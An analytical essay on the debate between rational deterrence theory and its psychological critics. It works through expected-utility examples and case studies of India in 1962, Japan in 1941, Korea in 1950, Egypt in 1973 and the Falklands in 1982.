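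Officials who know what a leader expects have reason to report whatever supports it, and the leader then treats their reports as independent confirmation. In the autumn of 1962 the Indian government ordered the army to drive Chinese troops from a ridge in the east. The corps commander objected that the plan was unrealistic, and the operation passed to B. M. Kaul, a general close to Nehru who had supported the forward policy. On 10 October Kaul watched Chinese troops attack an Indian position in strength, and flew to Delhi to report the danger. Two days later Nehru told reporters that the army had orders to clear the Chinese out. China attacked on both fronts on 20 October and routed the Indian forces within about a month.

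Some of this can be explained without psychology. *The Reputational Imperative* argues that Nehru refused in 1960 because he was concerned about reputation, since a concession made under pressure might have looked weak and invited further demands. A leader could reason that way without deceiving himself. But reputation does not explain the optimism of 1962, because a government worried about looking weak has good reason to find out whether its posts will be overrun. China's restraint at Galwan did give Indian officials some grounds for hope, so part of their mistake may have been an ordinary misreading of thin evidence. The treatment of the corps commander is better evidence of motivated bias, because leaders who were honestly uncertain about China had a reason to keep a sceptic in charge.

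Lebow traced a similar process in Germany in 1914 and in the United States in 1950, when American leaders discounted the danger that China would enter the Korean War. Defenders can also convince themselves that they don't face a painful choice. In *Rationality at the Brink* (1978), Jack Snyder examined how President Kennedy dealt with the conflict between avoiding war and preserving American prestige in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy argued that a compromise would reduce the risk of war for the moment but raise it later, which made firmness appear to serve both aims. Snyder treats this argument as a way of suppressing the conflict between them. That is hard to establish from the argument alone, since compromise sometimes does invite further demands. Kennedy's private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey also suggests that he never fully convinced himself.

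### Japan in 1941

If challengers act from need, a defender's pressure can make matters worse. In July and August 1941 the United States and other Western powers froze Japanese assets and then cut off Japan's oil, hoping to moderate its policy. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. Its leaders feared that without oil they would be unable to continue that war and would eventually be at their adversaries' mercy.

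Lebow sees the embargo as the catalyst for the attack on Pearl Harbor that December. Japanese leaders knew that the United States had a vastly larger economy and would eventually have the stronger navy. They also believed that the military balance would never again be as favourable to them as in 1941, and that diplomacy would not get them what they wanted. American power, which should have deterred them, gave them a reason to strike before the gap grew.

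Japan's leaders planned to cripple the American fleet by surprise and then negotiate from a strong position. They hoped that Washington would accept the initial defeat, withdraw from the western Pacific and leave Japan free to settle its war in China. The surprise attack so enraged the American public that Roosevelt and his chief military adviser, George Marshall, struggled for the rest of the war to keep the main effort directed at Germany.

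Lebow calls this wishful thinking, and the political half of the plan fits that description. But some of the men who chose war knew how poor the odds were. According to Konoe Fumimaro, the prime minister until October, the war minister Tojo Hideki told him that a man must sometimes jump with his eyes closed from the terrace of Kiyomizu temple, high above a hillside in Kyoto. The remark suggests that Tojo understood the danger. It seems well established that Japan's leaders acted from need, but self-deception explains only part of their decision.

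The oil embargo on Japan shows that one measure can make war more frightening and peace less tolerable at the same time. A defender that considers only how much its opponent fears war will overestimate its own safety. The embargo does not show that pressure fails in general. Japan was already expanding when the embargo began, and its troops had just moved into southern Indochina. If the United States had kept selling the oil, it might have faced a war later on worse terms.

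### Need as a low value of the status quo

A defender of the rational model can accept most of this history and reply that need is simply a low value for *S*, the status quo. In the starting case, with an unresisted gain worth 100 and a war worth −100, the threshold was 50 percent. If the challenger values the status quo at −60 instead of 0, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{G-S}{G-W}=\frac{100-(-60)}{100-(-100)}=\frac{160}{200}=0.8.$$

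The challenger attacks unless it thinks resistance is more than 80 percent likely. If the status quo is worth less than −100 to the challenger, no threat of this war can deter it.

Japan's decision fits this version of the model if *S* stands for everything that waiting would bring. Suppose giving in to American demands was worth −150 to Japan's leaders, and fighting later with little oil left was worth −250. Waiting was then worth −150 at best, so an immediate war, worth −100, was the better choice even if the United States was certain to resist.

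The model also limits the critics' argument. Suppose the status quo is worth −120 to a challenger, so that a war worth −100 cannot deter it. If the war is instead worth −900, the threshold is 220/1,000, so a chance of resistance of about 22 percent is enough to deter the challenger. The threat of a ruinous war can therefore deter a desperate challenger more easily than the threat of an ordinary one, provided that the larger threat does not itself make the status quo much worse.

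Lebow objected to bringing need into the theory in this way. Once utilities include national honour, a leader's hold on office and obligations to allies, the analyst needs rules for weighing these against each other, and deterrence theory has none. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the critics. In Lebow's account, a leader's sense of danger matters even if the danger isn't real. A researcher who infers desperation from the attack itself is also choosing a motive to fit what happened. The researcher needs evidence from before the attack, such as the records of Japanese leaders discussing their dwindling oil.

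Finding desperate challengers does not refute the rational model either. Challengers choose which commitments to test, and Fearon (2002) shows how these choices can distort the historical record. A state with little at stake will usually leave a firm commitment alone, so the states that do challenge one will tend to be unusually motivated, even if every leader calculates perfectly.

The critics can therefore claim that leaders often attack from need and that strategists neglected this, but a leader who attacks from need can still be weighing expected utility. Their case against the rational model itself has to rest on how leaders handle risk and evidence.

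Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, challenges the model's treatment of risk without assuming that leaders deceive themselves. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now or think they should have. They give losses extra weight, which can make coercive diplomacy hard, and they tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses. Offered a certain loss of 60 or a gamble with a 60 percent chance of losing 100 and a 40 percent chance of losing nothing, many people take the gamble, although the average loss is the same. A leader who regards the status quo as a loss may therefore attack at odds that would deter someone who compared only averages. Berejikian (2002), in *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, replaced rational choice with prospect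 theory in three standard deterrence games and derived conditions for success and causes of failure that run counter to the conventional account. The theory is difficult to apply to history because researchers must identify the reference point from evidence that predates the decision.

Motivated bias is harder to reconcile with the rational model. In the inequality, *S* and *p* are separate quantities, and a challenger's troubles at home are no evidence that the defender is weak. If Janis and Mann are right, a painful status quo makes a leader want to believe that the defender will give way, so *S* influences the leader's estimate of *p*.

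Suppose the status quo is worth −60 and the evidence supports a 90 percent chance of resistance. Attacking is worth 10 − 90 = −80, so a leader who reads the evidence correctly does not attack, despite the need. But if the leader cannot bear the status quo and comes to believe that the chance is only 60 percent, attacking seems worth 40 − 60 = −20, and the leader attacks. The defender might offer further proof of its resolve, but this leader has a motive to explain that away too.

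This account predicts, as the rational model does not, that leaders under heavy pressure to act will be more optimistic than people who have seen the same evidence under less pressure, and that their optimism will grow as the decision becomes harder to avoid. India in 1962 fits the first part fairly well, since some of the generals responsible for the fighting expected the Chinese response that the government discounted. Japan fits less well, because its leaders expected the United States to resist and hoped only that the Americans would not keep fighting for long.

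## Ordinary misperception and the position between the camps

A threat can also fail against a leader who has no particular wish to disbelieve it. In the starting case, with the status quo worth 0, an unresisted gain 100 and a war −100, attacking is better than the status quo only if resistance is less than 50 percent likely. If the true chance of resistance is 70 percent, attacking is worth 30 − 70 = −40, so a well-informed challenger holds back. A challenger that puts the chance at 40 percent expects 60 − 40 = 20 and attacks, even though the defender had the means and the will to fight.

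A government can make an error of this size without strong emotion. Suppose it has long thought its neighbour only 10 percent likely to resist, and new evidence, properly weighed, supports 70 percent. If it gives its old belief and the new evidence equal weight, its estimate will be (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 70) = 40 percent, which is 30 points too low.

### Errors that serve no wish

In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis says this habit of fitting new information to existing beliefs is probably the most pervasive of the ordinary errors, but he does not think it is always irrational. The scientist Michael Polanyi wrote that his laboratory's results contradicted the laws of nature every hour, and that he blamed experimental error because research would collapse if scientists took every anomaly at face value. Political evidence is at least as messy, and leaders who turned out to be right often ignored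 contrary facts as freely as those who were wrong.

People interpret ambiguous events to fit what they already believe, and this does damage when they don't notice it. They think the event has confirmed their view, so their confidence grows without new support. In experiments that Jervis cites, people gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer, but they were right only about 75 percent of the time.

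Leaders also tend to assume that their own intentions are plain, especially when they have no plans to expand. In 1962 American leaders thought it was obvious that they would not tolerate Soviet missiles in Cuba, so they saw no need for a great effort to deter Moscow from putting them there. Leaders can be just as wrong about what the other side wants. Theodore Roosevelt once warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought intervention would help them, so they began raiding the property.

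A rival usually looks more unified than it is, because outsiders see its decisions and miss the quarrels behind them. In 1989 Jervis cited studies of the Pacific war showing that opportunities were lost because one government failed to see the factional struggles inside the other. A rival can also look more hostile than it is. People who believe another state is an aggressor often assume that it could easily prove them wrong, but their suspicion also affects how they interpret its ambiguous gestures.

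Vivid recent cases also distort judgment. In the 1930s British analysts extrapolated from the few German raids on London in the First World War and overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25.

### China's warnings in 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. After landing at Inchon in September, that force drove the invaders back toward the 38th parallel, which had divided the two states. When the United States considered advancing further to unify the country, China warned it not to. In deterrence terms, this made China the defender and the United States the challenger, though American leaders would have rejected the label of challenger because they were repelling an invasion.

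The warnings came by several routes. A State Department (1950) telegram of 29 September passed on a Dutch diplomat's report from Beijing that the Communists were considering armed intervention if American forces crossed the parallel. Zhou Enlai, the premier and foreign minister, declared publicly that China would not "stand idle" if imperialists invaded its neighbour, according to China Mail's *China Not to Allow Invasion of Neighbour* (1950). On 3 October he summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. Two days later, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950) told American embassies that Panikkar had heard China would send troops if American forces crossed, but not if only South Koreans did.

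The threat may even have become clearer on its way to Washington. The summary in the History and Public Policy Program's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950) has Zhou saying only that China would "take charge of the issue". Washington received the plainer version, so vague wording cannot explain why it went ahead and sent troops across the 38th parallel within a week.

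According to the Wilson Center's *Chinese and American Misjudgment*, policymakers dismissed the warning as a bluff, although American intelligence had known since late summer about Chinese deployments along the Yalu, the river between China and North Korea. They paid more attention to Soviet forces in the Far East and, seeing little sign that Moscow meant to fight, concluded that China probably would not either. They also thought China was too weak to fight the United States alone. Wells, in *Fearing the Worst*, traces American decisions partly to the belief that China was a puppet of the Kremlin, when Stalin, Mao Zedong and North Korea's Kim Il-sung each had his own agenda. If the belief had been correct, Soviet military activity would have been a sensible guide to China's intentions.

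Truman and his advisers had also learned from the 1930s that giving in to an aggressor invites more aggression, and they saw the North Korean invasion as a move by world communism. They could therefore easily take a Chinese warning for another move in the same campaign, when it may have expressed China's fear for its own border.

American leaders did not intend to threaten China and, as Jervis stresses, thought everyone could see this, but Chinese leaders could not. At a politburo meeting on 5 October, Peng Dehuai, who would command the Chinese force, recalled that Japan had used Korea as a springboard for invading China. Because American leaders did not grasp this fear, Jervis argues, they never seriously weighed the losses from a war with China against the drawbacks of making concessions.

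Chinese troops began secretly crossing the Yalu in the second half of October. By the end of the month, American intelligence had identified parts of five Chinese divisions south of the river. Korean War Online's *Korean Service* reports that General J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, suggested the crossings might be a face-saving effort, since Zhou had said that China would not stand idly by. Collins thus used a warning meant to make Chinese intervention believable as a reason to discount the evidence of it. When asked, he acknowledged that the Chinese could become a real threat. In late November they attacked in force and drove the United Nations army back down the peninsula.

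Hindsight makes the American error look worse than it was. Many participants in the 5 October politburo meeting still stressed the dangers of intervening, so China's entry was not yet certain when Zhou spoke. It is also unclear whether stopping at the parallel would have kept China out. According to *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2015), Western scholars once agreed almost unanimously that the crossing triggered the intervention. But Mao also hoped to use a victory to "beat American arrogance", as the Wilson Center account puts it, and stopping at the parallel would not have removed that motive.

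### Telling the two kinds of error apart

Lebow attributes the same failure to motivated bias. In his view, American leaders were so preoccupied with the dangers of stopping that they could not see the dangers of continuing. This is plausible because they faced strong political pressure at home to act against communism.

Both motivated and unmotivated errors produce careless handling of evidence, so carelessness does not show which explanation is right. Only motivated errors depend on what people stand to lose, so the best evidence comes from cases where the stakes vary but the information does not. Jervis cites the historian Paul Schroeder, who found that British images of Russia before the Crimean War changed with Britain's need to see Russia as threatening or accommodating. Neither Russian behaviour nor long-standing beliefs explained the changes.

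Failure to check a belief is another clue that an error was motivated. Britain based much of its policy in the 1930s on the fear of bombing, yet nobody commissioned a competing estimate of the damage. Jervis suspects this was because the fear was useful to almost everyone. It justified the Royal Air Force's independence, gave supporters of appeasement a reason to avoid war, and gave their opponents a reason to rearm. Motivated errors can therefore be pessimistic as well as optimistic, so a researcher has to work out which belief would have been convenient before looking at what people believed.

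Researchers can also follow how beliefs change as warnings accumulate. A person making an ordinary error should become more worried, though too slowly, while a person protecting a choice should find new reasons to dismiss each warning. Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, applied something like this test to Korea and found that officials who doubted China would intervene drew increasingly worrying conclusions from its threats and intelligence reports. This finding counts against Lebow's explanation, at least for those officials.

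Ordinary error therefore seems enough to explain the misjudgments of October, but November is a harder case. By then American troops had fought Chinese ones, and General Douglas MacArthur, the United Nations commander, was still preparing to advance to the Yalu. Stopping would have meant giving up a victory that seemed close, so the motive to discount the danger had grown along with the evidence of it. But the Chinese had also broken off their first attacks in early November, which gave an honest observer some reason to think their aims were limited. The test is especially hard to apply to MacArthur, because he had the most at stake and had also been among those most convinced of Chinese weakness from the start.

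The two errors need different remedies. The government in the earlier example gives equal weight to an old belief of 10 percent and to new evidence. If the defender takes some unmistakable step that raises what the evidence supports from 70 to 95 percent, the government's estimate rises from 40 to 52.5 percent, and it holds back. But suppose the government cannot bear to back down, and cuts the weight it gives the evidence from a half to a third as the evidence becomes more alarming. Its estimate then falls to (⅔ × 10) + (⅓ × 95), or about 38 percent. At 38 percent attacking seems worth about 23, so the defender would do better to raise the value of the status quo to its rival above 23 than to send another warning.

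A signal has to be simple to overcome even an ordinary misperception. In 1965 an American official, John McNaughton, opposed sending Marines to Vietnam because their tanks would suggest a long stay. He preferred an airborne brigade without heavy equipment, which he thought would show Hanoi that the Americans would leave after a settlement. Jervis doubts that messages this subtle get past an adversary's preconceptions.

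### Jervis in 1989

Misperception alone does not contradict the rational model, since a challenger that estimates a 40 percent chance of resistance and attacks is acting on its own belief, even if it is wrong. In his contribution to the symposium, Jervis asked which theory each finding contradicts.

Many findings contradict only the early strategic writing, in which the danger usually comes from an opponent tempted by gain. Jervis noted that many earlier wars began instead with leaders choosing between "war now and war later", and he accepted that a full expected-utility theory covers such cases. Lebow and Stein answered that a theory widened this far would no longer be a theory of deterrence. Their objection has some merit, since the threat might then explain very little of the outcome, but it does not show that the leaders were irrational.

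Other findings fit no rational theory, because the behaviour is inconsistent. Jervis borrowed an example from the economist Richard Thaler about a man who would not sell a bottle of wine for $100 but had never paid more than $35 for one. Both choices are hard to explain with a single value for the wine. The same difficulty arises when a state would fight to keep a valley but would never have fought to acquire it.

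A government's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Jervis drew on research into cyclical majorities for this point. Suppose one minister prefers attack, then waiting, then concession. A second prefers waiting, then concession, then attack, and a third prefers concession, then attack, then waiting. A majority favours attack over waiting, waiting over concession, and concession over attack. Although no minister has made a mistake, no values of *S*, *G* and *W* can represent the government's preferences.

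Korea illustrates Jervis's other complaint, that a rational theory must take values and beliefs from outside itself. An analyst could not have learned from the inequality that Washington saw China as a Soviet puppet, or that Beijing remembered the Japanese invasion route through Korea. Jervis added that deterrence theory can describe the situations in which a challenge is likely, but that leaders cannot use it to determine whether they are in one.

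### Conditional theories and inducements

George and Smoke wanted a theory that would help with this diagnosis. They argued that deterrence fails through several causal processes, which they called equifinality, so a search for one law covering all failures would fail. Their 1974 book had distinguished challengers who seize their objective before the defender can react from those who make a small, reversible probe and those who apply pressure gradually. A tripwire force that stops a quick seizure may do little against gradual pressure. The book also listed thirteen ways in which deterrence between nuclear arsenals differs from deterrence in lesser conflicts.

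They instead proposed conditional generalisations about when deterrence suits a situation and when another policy would do better. An analyst would ask how strongly the challenger wants change and how long it can wait, because strong motivation can sometimes make up for inferior power. The analyst would consider inducements as well as threats. According to Levy, George thought that Kennedy handled the Cuban missile crisis well because he began with threats, to correct any impression of weakness, and discussed concessions only afterwards.

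Achen and Snidal's inequality is compatible with much of this, since a concession that improves the status quo for the challenger lowers the credibility a defender needs. The case studies add ways to recognise a challenger against whom the defender would lose less by conceding than by making its threat more believable. Achen and Snidal wrote that "analytic theory cannot do without case studies", and George and Smoke quoted the sentence back to them.

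Adding conditions risks giving every crisis its own rule. Later policy writing has moved in this direction. A 2022 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy quotes the analyst Kurt Guthe as saying that generalisations can help "but specifics are essential", and that planners must always ask who is deterring whom, from what, by what threat and in what circumstances. These are sensible questions, but a theory should also predict how the answers affect the outcome.

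### Downs on what each side lacked

In *The Rational Deterrence Debate*, Downs thought the psychologists needed formal methods for this purpose. The example of the government that reads 70 percent as 40 shows why. If the government always subtracts 30 points, the defender's true credibility must exceed 80 percent to deter it. If it instead averages the evidence equally with a prior belief of 10 percent, the defender needs more than 90 percent. And if it gives the evidence less than about 44 percent of the weight, its estimate will stay below 50 percent even when the defender is certain to resist. A defender could not learn which of these cases applied from a case study that found only that leaders "underestimate resolve."

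Formal theorists had to find out which biases leaders have and then either build them into the models or help governments get rid of them. Berejikian later did the first by rebuilding deterrence games on prospect theory. For the second, Downs cited proposals to reform how governments deliberate, including George's "multiple advocacy", in which leaders hear competing cases from advisers before they decide.

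Such reforms seem more promising against ordinary error than against motivated error. An adviser who knew China well might have persuaded Washington to stop treating Soviet troop movements as the main sign of Chinese intentions. But a leader who needs to believe that an opponent will back down can respond to the same adviser by looking for a rebuttal. *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information* reports that requiring people to justify their judgments helped members of the public but could strengthen motivated reasoning among politicians.

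## Egypt in 1973 and Argentina in 1982: weaker states that attacked

Weaker states do not always attack because they misjudge the defender. In October 1973 Egypt attacked Israel even though its leaders expected Israel to hit back hard. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, and by most accounts its leaders did not expect Britain to fight. Stein and Lebow used both wars as evidence against deterrence theory. In *Asymmetric Conflicts*, Paul (1994) also examined both wars but assumed that leaders weigh likely gains and losses before starting a war.

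### Egypt's miscalculation in 1969

In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours and took the whole Sinai peninsula within a week. The Suez Canal became the front line and closed to shipping. Egypt lost its canal tolls as well as Sinai's oil. Israel held the east bank with a chain of forts, the Bar-Lev Line, and relied on its air force and tanks to convince Egypt that another war would end like the last one.

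Stein examined the five occasions between 1969 and 1973 when Egyptian leaders seriously considered attacking Israel. Each time, she found, they concentrated almost entirely on their own needs and constraints. They talked about the humiliation of 1967, which they thought only a successful campaign could erase, and feared that détente between the superpowers would soon make military action impossible. They gave little thought to why Sinai mattered to Israel, which valued the warning time it provided and saw it as a test of Israeli resolve.

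In March 1969 President Gamal Abdel Nasser began the War of Attrition with heavy shelling across the canal. Egyptian forces were to wear down the Israeli forts, raid them, practise larger crossings, and finally seize and hold parts of the east bank to strengthen Egypt's position in later talks. Egyptian leaders thought Israel was very unlikely to respond by bombing deep inside Egypt. But Israel's army depended on reservists, who could not stay mobilised for long, and its strategists had always tried to avoid drawn-out wars. From January 1970 Israeli aircraft struck targets near Cairo, and Israel's aims grew to include Nasser's overthrow. By the ceasefire that August, Egypt had recovered no territory and, according to Ofer Israeli, had suffered 10,000 casualties.

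Lebow treats Egypt's decision to attack as bolstering. Egypt's leaders could neither accept the loss of Sinai nor muster the forces to retake it, so they persuaded themselves that a limited war would work. Their main assumptions were also hard to reconcile, because they meant to inflict enough casualties to make Israel give way, yet expected Israel not to escalate to prevent those losses.

These assumptions are not strictly contradictory. Israel might have held back for fear of bringing in the Soviet Union, which did send air-defence crews and pilots to Egypt once the deep bombing began. A rational planner could have gambled on that. But Israeli commandos had raided a power station far up the Nile in October 1968, so Egypt had recent evidence that Israel would strike its interior. Egypt's leaders badly misjudged how Israel would respond, in a way that favoured the plan they wanted to follow.

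### Sadat's limited war

Anwar Sadat became president when Nasser died in September 1970. He first tried diplomacy, including an offer in February 1971 to reopen the canal if Israel withdrew partway into Sinai. Israeli recounts that none of Sadat's initiatives before the war persuaded the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, to accept a partial territorial agreement. In July 1972 Sadat expelled his Soviet military advisers. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wanted Soviet influence out of the Middle East, but The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies* describes how Kissinger missed this signal. He also disregarded a warning from Sadat's envoy, Hafez Ismail, that war would come if diplomacy made no progress.

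Egyptian leaders still considered their forces inferior to Israel's, and Sadat thought the gap would widen if he waited. He dismissed one commander after another until he found generals who believed they could work around Israel's advantage in aircraft and tanks. They prepared a limited operation in which Egyptian troops would cross the canal, take a strip about ten kilometres deep and stay under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles on its west bank. Infantry with guided missiles would meet the Israeli tanks, while Syria attacked in the north to divide Israel's forces. Sadat hoped that outside powers would then impose a ceasefire before Israel could reverse the gains. He later recalled telling Nasser that holding even four inches of Sinai would change the whole situation.

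A state that expects to lose a full war might still start a limited one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the deadlock is worth −60 to Egypt and a failed attack would return Egypt to it.

| Option | Cost of fighting | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the deadlock | 0 | none | none | −60 |
| Full war to retake Sinai | 150 | 10% | 100 | −194 |
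| Limited war to restart diplomacy | 40 | 50% | 80 | −30 |

The limited war is worth (0.5 × 80) + (0.5 × −60) − 40 = −30, which is better than the deadlock. This figure already assumes that Israel will fight, so further proof of Israeli resolve would not change it. Formal theorists would call Israel's threat credible but not capable, because Egypt preferred the limited war to the status quo. To deter Egypt, Israel would have had to raise Egypt's losses from the fighting above 70, reduce the plan's chance of success below about 29 percent, or offer enough in negotiations that the status quo was no longer a loss for Egypt.

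Israel's military strength was still far more than enough to keep Egypt from launching a full war. George and Smoke called such outcomes mixed, because deterrence stops the riskier options but the challenger finds a less risky one. Lebow accepted that mixed outcomes occur but found George and Smoke's examples unpersuasive, though October 1973 seems to be a good example of a mixed outcome.

Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The Egyptians lost a few hundred men in the crossing, though their planners had feared thousands, and they beat back an Israeli counterattack two days later. On 14 October Sadat overrode his chief of staff's advice and sent tanks beyond the missile cover, partly to relieve the Syrians. Israel destroyed about 250 of them. Israeli troops then crossed to the west bank of the canal and had encircled Egypt's Third Army by the time the fighting stopped.

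### Whether Egypt misjudged Israel in 1973

Lebow describes Egypt's decision to attack in 1973 in two ways. In one account, Egyptian leaders correctly judged Israel's resolve and its response. They expected a major counterattack and heavy losses, but attacked because inaction seemed worse. In the other, their estimates were grossly distorted. They assumed that Israel would accept losing its positions on the canal, even though Egypt had been unable to accept the same kind of loss after 1967.

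The two descriptions are compatible if they apply to different stages of the war. A government can correctly expect its enemy to counterattack but misjudge whether the enemy will eventually give up the territory. Lebow described Japan's leaders in 1941 similarly.

Even so, the charge of distortion is hard to reconcile with the plan. Sadat was counting on outside powers to impose a ceasefire, which he would hardly have needed if he had expected Israel to accept its losses. It was reasonable to expect a ceasefire because the superpowers had helped end the earlier Arab-Israeli wars, and they did so again in 1973. The encirclement of the Third Army is also poor evidence against the original estimates, since it followed an advance that the limited plan was designed to avoid. It may be evidence that Sadat's judgment worsened after the first success.

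Sadat's dismissal of his generals resembles Nehru's treatment of the corps commander who doubted the attack on the Chinese-held ridge in 1962. A leader who keeps replacing advisers until one agrees is likely to hear what he wants to hear. But Egypt's generals built their strategy around their army's weakness, while Nehru's government ignored the weakness of its posts. The war minister Sadat removed in October 1972 had wanted to wait for enough weapons to fight a much larger war. His successors planned a smaller one that accounted in detail for Israel's aircraft and tanks.

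The later return of Sinai supports the view that Sadat calculated well. Israel withdrew from the canal under a January 1974 agreement and from the rest of the peninsula in stages that ended in April 1982, under the 1979 peace treaty. Quandt (2023) writes that one result of the war was Egypt's shift away from the other Arab states and toward becoming a major client of the United States.

The way the war led to negotiations is better evidence that Sadat calculated soundly than the return of Sinai by itself, since a good outcome can follow a bad decision. The war made the deadlock too dangerous for Washington to leave alone, roughly as Sadat had intended. He was also lucky that Kissinger pressed Israel not to destroy the trapped Third Army. The treaty required him to recognise Israel and make a separate peace, which most Arab governments condemned.

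Lebow and Stein can accept nearly all of this, since they never claimed that every leader who defies a threat has miscalculated. The October 1973 war is evidence against the view that military superiority was enough to deter Egypt. It is consistent with the basic condition for deterrence, that a state must expect attacking to leave it worse off than the status quo, because Egypt expected a limited war to leave it better off.

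### Why Israel did not expect the attack

Much like that strategist, Israeli intelligence officers believed that Egypt would not start a war it was certain to lose. This working assumption was known as the *konzeptzia*, Hebrew for "concept". They expected Egypt to wait until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep into Israel, and Syria to wait for Egypt.

Kissinger similarly assumed that Sadat could not resort to force and would end up worse off if he did, according to the diplomat Martin Indyk, whom The Cairo Review quotes. Kissinger later gave a cultural explanation for the failure to foresee the attack, saying that Western analysts could not understand the Arab rationality of "starting an unwinnable war to restore self-respect". Rezk disputes this explanation in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*. Analysts did not need special insight into Arab culture to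 see that a war Egypt could not win on the battlefield could still restart negotiations. Israeli and American officials had in mind roughly the calculation in the full-war row of the table above, and that calculation did imply that Egypt would not attack.

The concept also rested on good information. A well-placed Egyptian source had reported that Egypt was waiting for the aircraft and missiles, which was true until late 1972. When Sadat decided to go ahead without them, Israeli analysts continued to believe he was waiting. In the spring of 1973 Israel responded to signs of an attack by calling up some reserves, at considerable expense, and no attack came. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had said that war was unlikely, so the episode raised his standing. That autumn Egypt disguised its preparations as an annual exercise, and on 5 October Zeira still thought war improbable. Israel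 began a general mobilisation only a few hours before the attack.

Ordinary misperception explains much of this, since the concept had been accurate and the spring alarm seemed to confirm it. The belief was also convenient, because if Israel was secure, it could avoid both another costly call-up and painful territorial concessions. The available evidence does not clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

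Because Israel was surprised, the case also provides only limited evidence about threats. Israel relied on general deterrence, meaning its standing reputation for winning. It made almost no attempt at immediate deterrence because it did not believe that a challenge had begun. An earlier mobilisation might have stopped Sadat by lowering his chance of a successful crossing, but a verbal warning probably would not have, since he already expected Israel to fight.

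### Argentina's seizure of the Falklands

Britain had held the Falkland Islands since 1833, and Argentina, which calls them the Malvinas, had never given up its claim. About 1,800 people lived there, and nearly all of them wanted to stay British. The islands lie about 500 kilometres from the Argentine coast and nearly 13,000 from Britain. Britain had nuclear weapons and a far more capable navy, but in the area it had only a few dozen marines and HMS *Endurance*, a lightly armed ice patrol ship. Argentina could therefore take the islands in a day, and Britain would then have to decide whether to send a fleet to recover them.

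British policy gave Argentina several reasons to doubt that Britain would defend the Falklands. A 1981 defence review announced the withdrawal of *Endurance* and cuts to the surface fleet, and the government agreed to sell an aircraft carrier to Australia. A new nationality law denied full citizenship to many of the islanders. Ministers had also explored handing sovereignty to Argentina and leasing the islands back, an idea that met fierce opposition in Parliament. When Argentina set up a station on Southern Thule, another British-held island, in 1976, Britain protested but left it there. In 1977 Britain sent a submarine and two frigates to the South Atlantic as a precaution, but it kept the deployment secret, so the ships could hardly have deterred Argentina.

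Argentina's military junta faced a deep recession, inflation of more than 100 percent and growing opposition. General Leopoldo Galtieri became president in December 1981, and the navy's commander, Admiral Jorge Anaya, was eager to recover the Falkland Islands. The junta began planning that winter for a landing later in 1982 if talks failed. On 19 March, Argentine scrap-metal workers raised their flag on the British island of South Georgia, and Britain sent HMS *Endurance* with marines to remove them. The junta expected British reinforcements to follow, so on 26 March it decided to invade within days. It intended to leave a small garrison and negotiate.

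The junta's members appear to have believed that Britain would protest but not fight, and that the United States, which Argentina was helping in Central America, would stay neutral or restrain Britain. President Reagan telephoned Galtieri on 1 April to warn him that Britain would fight, but the invasion force was already at sea. Argentine troops landed the next day. Britain sent a naval task force, the United States took Britain's side by the end of April, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. The war killed 649 Argentine and 255 British servicemen, as well as three islanders. Galtieri lost office within days, and military rule ended the following year.

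### Wishful thinking or a weak threat

Lebow blames wishful thinking by both governments. British ministers could not concede sovereignty without a revolt in Parliament, and they did not want to pay for a proper defence. They avoided the choice by believing that talks could continue and that Argentina would apply pressure gradually before it used force. The junta wanted the islands but was in no position to fight Britain, and it believed that Britain would let them go. Each government's hope encouraged the other's. Because British ministers expected no attack, they saw little harm in withdrawing a patrol ship, which made the junta more hopeful that Britain would give up the islands.

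A supporter of the rational model can explain the invasion more simply. In the starting case, a challenger attacks if it thinks the chance of resistance is below 50 percent. If the withdrawal of *Endurance* and the other signals supported an estimate of 25 percent, the expected payoff from attacking was 75 − 25 = 50. On this reading, Argentina did what the theory predicts when a defender's threat is weak.

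On 31 March, the British defence secretary, John Nott, told Margaret Thatcher that his ministry did not think Britain could retake the islands once Argentina had seized them. Admiral Henry Leach, the head of the navy, then convinced her that it could. Argentine officers could hardly have been certain that Britain could retake the islands when the British cabinet had not yet settled the question. Britain's commitment also falls well short of Lebow's standard for a deterrence failure, which requires a defensible commitment and visible resolve. The Falklands are not among the ten failures on which he based his general argument.

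The junta misread Britain's earlier behaviour. A government that will discuss handing over remote islands may still fight when someone takes them by force, because the seizure adds a humiliation and a precedent to the loss. Jervis's example of the man and his bottle of wine describes much the same pattern. Leaders could overlook it simply by failing to see the matter from London's point of view, an ordinary error that doesn't require a wish to be deceived.

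The timing of the invasion is also hard to explain as a calculation about British weakness. In April 1982 Argentina had only five air-launched Exocet missiles. By the end of the year it would have received more of the Exocets and French aircraft it had ordered, and Britain would have had fewer ships. A junta that took the risk of war seriously had strong reasons to wait. Fear of British reinforcements was a reason to hurry, but the junta invaded while Britain could still send two carriers. The timing makes more sense if the junta's members thought war was unlikely at any date.

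### The diversionary explanation

Another common explanation is that the junta started a diversionary war, one meant to rally the public behind its leaders and draw attention away from trouble at home. This would be a particularly self-serving form of need-driven challenge. The Falklands became the standard example of a diversionary war, partly because crowds that had been protesting against the junta cheered it after the landing.

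Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, tested the diversionary theory of war on two cases that should favor it, the Falklands and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus. He found surprisingly little support for it in either, which leaves less reason to trust the theory in other cases.

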